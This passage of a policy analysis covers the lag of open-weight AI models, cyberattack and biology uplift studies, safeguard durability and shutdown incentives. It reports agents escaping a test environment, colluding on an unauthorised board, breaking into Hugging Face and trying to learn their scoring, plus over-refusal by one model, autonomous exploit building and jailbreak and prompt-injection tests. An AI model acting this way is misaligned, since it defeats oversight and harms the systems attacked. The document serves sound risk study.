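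Much of this disagreement is over DeepSeek-R1, which appeared 4.3 months after o1-preview and matched several of its scores. The forum analysis therefore records a very short lag in early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still 12 points behind on their own mix of tests, and did not count the gap as closed until an improved version appeared in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The lag appears to have grown since then if the starting figure is 4.3 months, but to have shrunk if it is 8.5. Neither trend is strong enough to project into the future.

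Cloutier and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust test scores altogether. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

The true lag is longer than the gap between release dates, because closed developers have models before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, Amazon published Ergo, a model at Fable 5's level, about 289 days (nine and a half months) after Anthropic first had one. Amazon presumably also took time to test Ergo, so its research may trail Anthropic's by less than that.

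The extra months before release help the developer more than the public, because a hospital, for example, can't prepare for an ability it hasn't heard of. Those months add to society's adaptation buffer only if the developer warns people or gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Cyberattacks and long tasks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most careful study of the lag in one dangerous field. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways and compared them with earlier closed models.

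One part used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

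The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's main example is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 but then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

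AISI estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use.

| Models compared | One run of the simulated attack | One narrow task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

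These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. DeepSeek is also worse value than its very low price for a simulated attack suggests, because the model didn't get as far.

The study's simulated networks had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. AISI had few such networks and treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

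GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 arrived within weeks and partly repeated them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai published its weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

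Epoch AI built a separate hacking index from about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about constructing attacks. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's study, because that study used different tests.

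Other developers catch up faster on some skills than on others. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Fable 5 at finding known security flaws only two months after Fable 5's release, although Axios noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed at turning flaws into working attacks. A government that relied on a single average lag would have underestimated how quickly other developers could catch up at finding flaws.

The research group Lyptus measured AI models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human expert. According to The Decoder, the best models in early 2026 could handle tasks of about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

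Lyptus also found that raising the token budget from two million to ten million took GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour ones. At the usual pace of progress, that improvement would have taken about ten months. An attacker with an older model and a larger token budget might therefore get as far as one with a newer model, although GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that more tokens don't always help.

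### How a fixed ability gets cheaper

A lag measures how far open models are behind a frontier that keeps advancing. Toner was concerned with the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. That cost falls whether or not open models keep up with the frontier, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

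ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln *r* years.

A common historical estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). At the chip rental prices used earlier, its training cost would fall from about $1.4 million to $14,000. Under the draft treaty on a halt, a model that needs just over the banned amount of compute today could be trained without any monitoring in a little over four years.

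The compute needed would take 6.6 years to fall a hundredfold if it halved each year, 2.9 years if it fell fivefold each year, and two years if it fell tenfold each year.

Epoch AI's data on individual models include some much faster falls. In each row below, the later model scored at least as well as the earlier one on the general index.

| Earlier model | Later model | Fall in training compute | Time between releases |
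|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Google's Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 11-fold | 5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8-fold | 3 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 86-fold | 7 months |

These extreme cases exaggerate the general trend. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the top row covers nearly two years of research and implies that the compute needed fell a little over threefold a year. Epoch's compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI, its developer, may have used far more compute than the model needed. Later developers can also copy published methods or use distillation. But compute limits are meant to stop developers who copy, so a limit that assumes a threefold yearly fall may be too loose.

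A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to use, because recent models do much of their work by producing long chains of reasoning. But the cost of using them has also fallen quickly. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, which was only five months older.

Capable models eventually fit on home computers, where nobody can monitor them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Its newer data fit that finding. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on the general index in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025. With each weight compressed to four bits, a model this size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card.

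Compression makes a model somewhat less accurate, and small models may do better on public tests than on long, unfamiliar tasks. The lag is therefore probably longer than a year for the hardest tasks. But if a year is roughly right for general ability, people could run at home something like the frontier models of spring 2026 by the middle of 2027.

### What a lag of months permits

People who want to keep the most capable systems in few hands can expect a head start of about six months, and perhaps nine or ten months on harder work. That gives a well-staffed software company enough time to fix its products before attackers can download an equally capable model, but it is far too short for the open-source maintainers whose backlog would take almost four years to clear, or for anyone preparing a whole population for a new virus. The lag justifies releasing dangerous models in stages, but it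 gives little support to plans that depend on closed weights staying out of reach for years.

A halt by the United States alone would gain a similar amount of time, in line with MIRI's estimate. A worldwide halt would end the race, but it would not stop the fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. If that requirement drops threefold a year, inspectors would have to cut the compute limit by two-thirds every year to keep the same ability out of reach, unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed the fall.

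A short lag is mostly good news for advocates of broad access. Students, small firms and most governments can do nearly everything they want with a six-month-old model, so they get many of the benefits even if nobody publishes a frontier model. But a short lag in time can still mean a large gap in ability. Since reasoning models appeared, the frontier on Epoch's general index has risen more than twice as fast as before, so a six-month lag now means a gap of more than twice as many points. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a company or government that is six months ahead could have far more power over everybody else than it would today.

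The evidence mostly supports those who want to prepare for the spread of capabilities, but it also shows that they have little time. Toner found that many supporters of nonproliferation would settle for a delay of a year or two. None of these measurements shows a lag that long, even counting the time before a model's release.

The best evidence for settling the dispute would come from a neutral body testing every important model, open and closed, on the same private set of long tasks for several years. The body should measure the lag from the day defenders first had access to the closed model, because that is when they can begin to prepare. If the lag grew to two years and stayed there through several generations of models, restriction would give slow institutions time they could use. If it stayed near six months, restriction would mainly help the organisations that can already act that fast.

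The cost of a fixed ability needs to be tracked separately from the lag, because it could keep falling even if the lag grew. If an ability were available only in closed models for two years and reached home computers a year later, defenders would have three years to repair their systems. After that, anyone with a good graphics card could use it against any system still unrepaired.

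## What harm actors behind the frontier can do

An attacker who is six months behind has a model about as good as the best one from six months ago. How much harm that allows depends on the kind of attack. A software company can use a newer model to fix flaws in its software before attackers get an equally good one, so an old model may do little damage if the company keeps up. Making a dangerous virus, however, takes a fixed amount of knowledge and skill, so a model that can supply what a novice lacks is just as useful after someone releases a better one.

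### Attacks built from published fixes

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so when it fixes a security flaw, the fix appears in the published code before the updated browser reaches Firefox's 200 million users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. During it, anyone who studies the fix may be able to work out the flaw and attack users who don't yet have the update.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into exploits, meaning working attacks on a flaw, without human help. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only information public on the release date and up to 48 hours to build an exploit. It succeeded against all six, once in 12 hours, using about $1,000 of compute per version.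 Opening the attacker's web page, without clicking on anything, would have exposed the files on a user's computer and the passwords saved in their browser. No company hosting the model blocked the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the target, or about $17,000 per successful attack. A serious criminal group could afford that, but a teenager probably couldn't. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make the next attempt harder. Spending about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attacks. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers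 more than defenders overall.

Frontier models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These success rates aren't comparable with Epoch's, because Epoch's model needed only one way into each release, while Anthropic tested individual patches. But by the end of August, anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had in April considered too dangerous for general release.

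According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting early access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. This is strong evidence that early access helps a capable defender. But Epoch's attacks still worked in September and October, partly because each fix gives attackers a clue about the bug, which they can use until users receive the fix.

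A better model alone doesn't solve this problem for defenders. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a repair waits the full seven days and an attacker needs between 12 hours and two days to exploit the flaw, users could be exposed for five days or more. Epoch recommends keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and moving them out of testing faster. A large browser maker can make these changes to its release process more easily than a volunteer project can.

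### What attackers have done so far

Records of real attacks look much less alarming than the Firefox experiment. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, about twice as many as in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only about 1.4% of them, and that this share has stayed steady. The share peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

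Attackers don't seem to favor flaws found with AI over other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 1,061 flaws found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Much of the increase in reported flaws comes from software makers searching their own products, and attackers may never get to use a flaw that the software's maker repairs first. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update repaired 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers were known to have used. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concludes that giving frontier models to defenders is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers get to the flaws first.

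Because the total number of flaws doubled, a steady 1.4% share means that twice as many were exploited. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. Cornelißen put the year's total at 1,363 by mid-November. If VulnCheck compiled both figures the same way, it added about 190 a month from July onwards. Some of those may be older attacks discovered late, but an increase this large deserves more attention than the percentage.

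Other counts also rose, though by less. Google's security researchers found that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose from eight a month to 11. Cisco's security unit, Talos, found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% in a year when recorded flaws grew 105%.

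None of these figures measures harm. Talos points out that the government's list counts flaws, while attackers can use one working exploit against thousands of organisations. If criminals used the same 20 flaws to break into ten times as many hospitals, the list wouldn't change. Officials also add a flaw only after they have evidence of an attack, so the list lags behind events. And most of these figures come from before 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so we can learn little from them about what criminals can do with a model that good.

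Attackers are getting faster at exploiting software flaws. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 reports that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Both figures can be true only if the companies are tracking different sets of flaws, so neither reliably shows how long a hospital has to install an update. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely changed since 2024.

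There is some direct evidence of criminals using AI for this work. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers had planned to use it widely, and Google may have stopped them in time. Google inferred AI's role from features of the code, such as excessive explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026). These features are reasonable evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that the attackers couldn't have written it themselves.

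In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). People on forums exaggerate, and these discussions don't show that anyone has used the model in an attack. Still, criminals seem unlikely to ignore a free model that security professionals recommend to one another.

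### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most striking AI cyberattack of 2026 came from a leading developer. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, and much less to steal the answers.

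Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't keep up with a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week.

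Advocates of open models can fairly point out that no ban on open weights would have prevented this attack. The agents' developer kept its weights secret, had a large safety staff and was running a safety test. A model months behind the frontier was also useful in the defence, and Hugging Face didn't need a competitor's permission to use it. The case doesn't show how much the model contributed, or whether a closed one would have done as well.

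Supporters of restriction can argue just as fairly that if agents can do this by accident while their developer is watching, people who want to cause damage could do it on purpose once they have similar agents, and nobody would be there to switch the agents off. Hugging Face also employs people who know AI models extremely well, so its successful use of GLM-5.2 is poor evidence of what a school or a town council could do under attack.

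### Trials of whether models help novices in biology

In biology, nobody has a record of attacks from which to calculate a share, so the best evidence comes from trials comparing novices who have AI models with novices who have only the internet.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had taken. About 90% said the models'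 safeguards had given them little trouble.

Laboratory work produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the largest trial. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | With a model | Without |
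|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Average score for a written plan | 63% | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.2 times the control group's | – |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Share who completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have done anything from lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

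The most natural explanation is that models supply knowledge far better than practical skill. A novice can read correct instructions and still contaminate the sample. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that materials, equipment and experience are real barriers. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and people can now download models that do better on general tests. The trial also gave beginners only a few weeks, while a determined group could practise for a year or recruit somebody with laboratory training.

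Even a small increase in each person's chance of success could matter if many more people try. Suppose 1,000 people attempt to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If models make each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%. If models also lead ten times as many people to try, it rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk may depend mainly on how many people try, which no trial with volunteers can measure.

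### Why defence may cost more in biology

Amodei argues that attackers have the advantage in biology largely because defenders need time to respond, and the arithmetic of epidemics supports him. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which turns one case into about a million. International health organisations have set 100 days as an ambitious target for developing a vaccine, and people would then still have to manufacture and distribute it.

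An attack also costs less than defending against it, because the attacker needs only one virus that works. But isolating infected people, wearing masks and cleaning indoor air can slow an epidemic before any vaccine exists. A terrorist's virus would also have to spread well between people, which is hard to achieve and dangerous to test.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave more than a 10% chance that weapons and cyberattacks made with AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate is therefore not a forecast of a pandemic, since a computer worm that caused losses that large without killing anyone would also count. The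 experts also gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that some were reluctant to give low numbers.

### Developers that test less, and users who take less care

An irresponsible developer could also cause harm without a malicious customer, by releasing a system that its users can't control. There is little public evidence on whether trailing developers test for this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities. The two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, both received an F overall.

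Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer journalists' questions about it, according to The Next Web. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Z.ai may have run tests without publishing them, and it did delay GLM-5.3 to test it for misuse in cyberattacks. But the stated purpose of that delay was to limit what hackers could do with the model, not to check whether it would act against its users' wishes.

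Some Chinese researchers do test for loss of control. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for deception, copying themselves and carrying out AI research without supervision. It concluded that none had crossed its most serious thresholds. A Chinese developer that skips these tests therefore can't blame a lack of methods. But running tests isn't enough to prevent harm, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during one.

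Careless users face a more ordinary danger. If a firm lets an AI agent read its email, somebody can send a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the firm. CAISI tried this on GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. A firm that switched to GLM-5.2 from an older open model would probably be safer, which is a point in favour of publishing better open models.

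An attacker doesn't need a frontier model when a company has left a new AI tool open to the internet. The software around a model can be less secure than the model itself. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products and saw recent activity against ten of them. In one case, reported by The Next Web, attackers broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, collected passwords and keys, and tried to spread to other machines.

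### Safeguards on models that anyone can change

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a safeguard depends on the wording of a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions, even when CAISI used publicly known wording to try to get around its refusals. But when ten tasks asked it to build exploits and mentioned no malicious purpose, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.

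SaferAI got a starker result from its own tasks, which included hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. Refusing that often would also frustrate professional network defenders. The safeguards on closed models can fail too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google, unlike Z.ai, can still fix these weaknesses for every user.

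CAISI tested only what people could get from GLM-5.2 by asking, so its results set a lower limit on what a capable attacker with the model's weights can obtain. For such an attacker, the model's ability matters more than whether it refuses requests. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 scored 32% at building exploits, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and came within six or seven points of Opus 4.8.

Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards and reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and similar work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail.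 Safeguards on a published model have to withstand every future attempt to remove them, so passing one researcher's test provides little assurance.

Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. The protection lasted through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

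That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. At the chip prices used earlier for training runs, retraining a model this size on 300 million tokens would cost less than $20. The harder part for an attacker would be finding the right material and knowing what to do with it, which could stop a novice but probably not a government. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, so a model connected to a search engine might find much of what its developer had removed.

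Filtering also relies on sorting enormous amounts of text correctly. Modular training is meant to reduce that reliance by steering what a model learns about one subject into a separate group of weights, which the developer can delete before publication. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested a version on small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some text was mislabeled, the method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as much retraining as after an older method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

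When Amodei said that open-weight models might become safer, he mentioned newer work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If the method works on large models, a developer could reserve the complete model for approved scientists and publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. The Wikipedia experiment is still far from that, because its models were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3 and contained little knowledge that anyone would want to hide.

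Biology suits these methods because most users never need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Hacking ability is much harder to remove, because finding a security flaw takes the same skills as finding any other programming mistake, and a model without them would be a poor programmer. GLM-5.3's large improvement at hacking came during post-training, when Z.ai had it practise, so filtering the original text wouldn't have prevented it. A developer that wants to publish a strong coding model therefore has no good safeguard against cyberattacks to build into the weights, and the protection has to come from better-defended software.

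Before publishing a model, a developer can at least find out how dangerous it could become if others retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this by retraining its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This test is far more useful than counting refusals, and governments could reasonably require it from any developer that wants to publish a frontier model.

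### What would show that defenders can stay ahead

Repeating Epoch's experiment after every major open-weight release would give the most direct evidence of whether early access to better models is enough to protect software. Researchers would use each new model to attack the current versions of browsers, hospital systems and other common programs, with the same budget each time. If early access is enough, the attacks should start to fail even as the open models improve. Chrome withstood the attack in Epoch's experiment, which is encouraging, but Epoch expected that better open models might succeed where GLM-5.3 had failed. A fair test would also include programs that small organisations run and seldom update.

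Talos believes that AI is working through a limited stock of old mistakes and hasn't found any new kind of flaw. It therefore expects reports of newly found flaws to peak soon and then fall, even as the models searching for them improve. In an earlier case, discoveries of one newly recognised type of flaw rose from 2000 to 2005 and then declined. If reports keep rising for years, either the stock is much larger than Talos thinks or programmers are adding new flaws as fast as AI finds the old ones.

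Governments and insurers should also count successful break-ins and the damage they cause, separately for large and small organisations. If losses fell at banks but rose at schools, that would mean only well-staffed defenders were ahead of attackers, which counts of exploited flaws can't show.

Researchers need to repeat the laboratory trial in biology with more participants and with current open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed under secure conditions. If about 6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A clear null result from a trial of that size would be strong evidence that the need for practical skill still protects people.

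Health agencies could run exercises in which AI helps them respond to an unfamiliar but harmless virus, and time each step from the first sample to a vaccine ready for distribution. If infections doubled every five days, cutting the response from 100 days to 30 would reduce their growth during the response from about a millionfold to 64-fold.

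## Who would refuse to shut a system down, and why

If tests showed that a model could help someone start a pandemic, most people running it would probably stop once they understood the danger. A few would refuse, and what could change their minds depends on their reasons. Inspections might reassure a government that fears its rival, but they would not sway a cult that wants the pandemic. There is good evidence that people hold each of the motives below, but much less that any of them has kept a dangerous AI system running, mainly because hardly anyone has yet received a serious order to stop one.

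### States that fear a rival

A government may refuse to halt because it expects its rival to cheat, although it would prefer that both stopped. Another may want to get ahead, and would carry on even if it knew its rival had stopped. These motives look the same from outside because both governments keep building.

Suppose two governments must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop developing more capable AI. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the government that is choosing.

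| Its choice | The other stops | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue, if it is distrustful | 3 | 2 |
| Continue, if it is ambitious | 5 | 2 |

If the chance that the other government stops is *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* on average. For the distrustful government, continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so it should stop when *p* is above two thirds. At 60% confidence, continuing is worth 2.6 and stopping 2.4, while at 70% continuing is worth 2.7 and stopping 2.8. For the ambitious government, continuing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however sure it is that the other will stop.

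Verification can therefore solve the problem of distrust. If inspections raise each government's confidence that the other will stop from 60% to 70%, both should stop, and each gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. But an ambitious government has a stronger reason to continue once it learns that its rival has stopped.

Inspections restrain an ambitious government only if getting caught has consequences. Suppose its rival restarts its own work as soon as it discovers cheating, which puts the two back level. If the chance of discovery is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, and it stops being worthwhile once *d* is above one third. That threshold is encouragingly low, but it assumes that the rival finds out in time to catch up, which it may not if a few months' head start is decisive.

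Governments also have to guess at each other's motives. A distrustful government that sees a 40% chance that its rival is ambitious can't be more than 60% confident that the rival will stop, so it continues. If the rival is just as distrustful, both race although neither wants to.

Evidence of danger could change an ambitious government's mind. If continuing alone is worth 5 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, its expected value falls below 4 once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 20%. The government would then prefer a joint halt, which is worth 4, and inspections could assure it that others had stopped too. This is one reason to take seriously Singer's idea that Beijing might change its position after Chinese companies see catastrophic risk in their own models.

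Nobody knows whether distrust or ambition drives the American and Chinese governments, and it may be neither. Donald Trump's lack of interest in pacing AI development and Beijing's charge of "fearmongering" would fit either motive, or disbelief in the danger. Scher and colleagues mostly assume distrust, and their draft agreement gives each side its own means of checking for secret projects.

### Earlier refusals, and restraint that held

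North Korea is the usual example of a state that refused collective restraint. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the frozen site for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

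Both motives fit this history. North Korea could point to the unfinished reactors and to an American president who had called it part of an "axis of evil". But in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, which suggests the accusation was at least partly right. The inspections worked at the site they covered but gave little assurance about the rest of the country. A halt on AI would have the same weakness if inspectors saw only the data centres a government declared.

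The Soviet Union secretly refused to give up biological weapons. It signed the 1972 convention banning them, then built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already given up its own programme, but Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who later defected, said he had believed the Americans were still making such weapons. The convention had no inspections that could have shown him he was wrong. Distrust may explain what some Soviet scientists thought, but the programme's size also suggests the government wanted the weapons for their own sake.

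Governments have shown restraint in other cases. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after Cold War tensions had eased and the main military threat to the country had diminished. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Governments have also almost entirely phased out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had found substitutes, and countries that agreed to the phase-out restricted trade with those that did not.

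These successes are only partly reassuring about AI. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, its citizens lost little that they used every day. CFCs were valuable, but companies could sell substitutes. To halt AI, governments would have to give up a technology that earns money, strengthens armies and may cure diseases, and no substitute yet does all three.

### Firms with money and customers to lose

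AI companies often shut models down. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models on one day in February 2026, when it had newer ones to offer. Companies have much more reason to resist when the model is their newest and best. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to pause Fable 5, according to the government.

The most obvious reason to refuse is lost revenue. Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 and reached a then-record $20.3 million that month. A company that stops selling its best model immediately loses that kind of income and may permanently lose some customers.

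A company has a more respectable reason to refuse when its customers depend on its model. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one Chinese model in a larger system. If a hospital or bank needed that long, a sudden shutdown could hurt innocent people, and the developer could truthfully say so. This excuse gets stronger as more of the economy uses the model.

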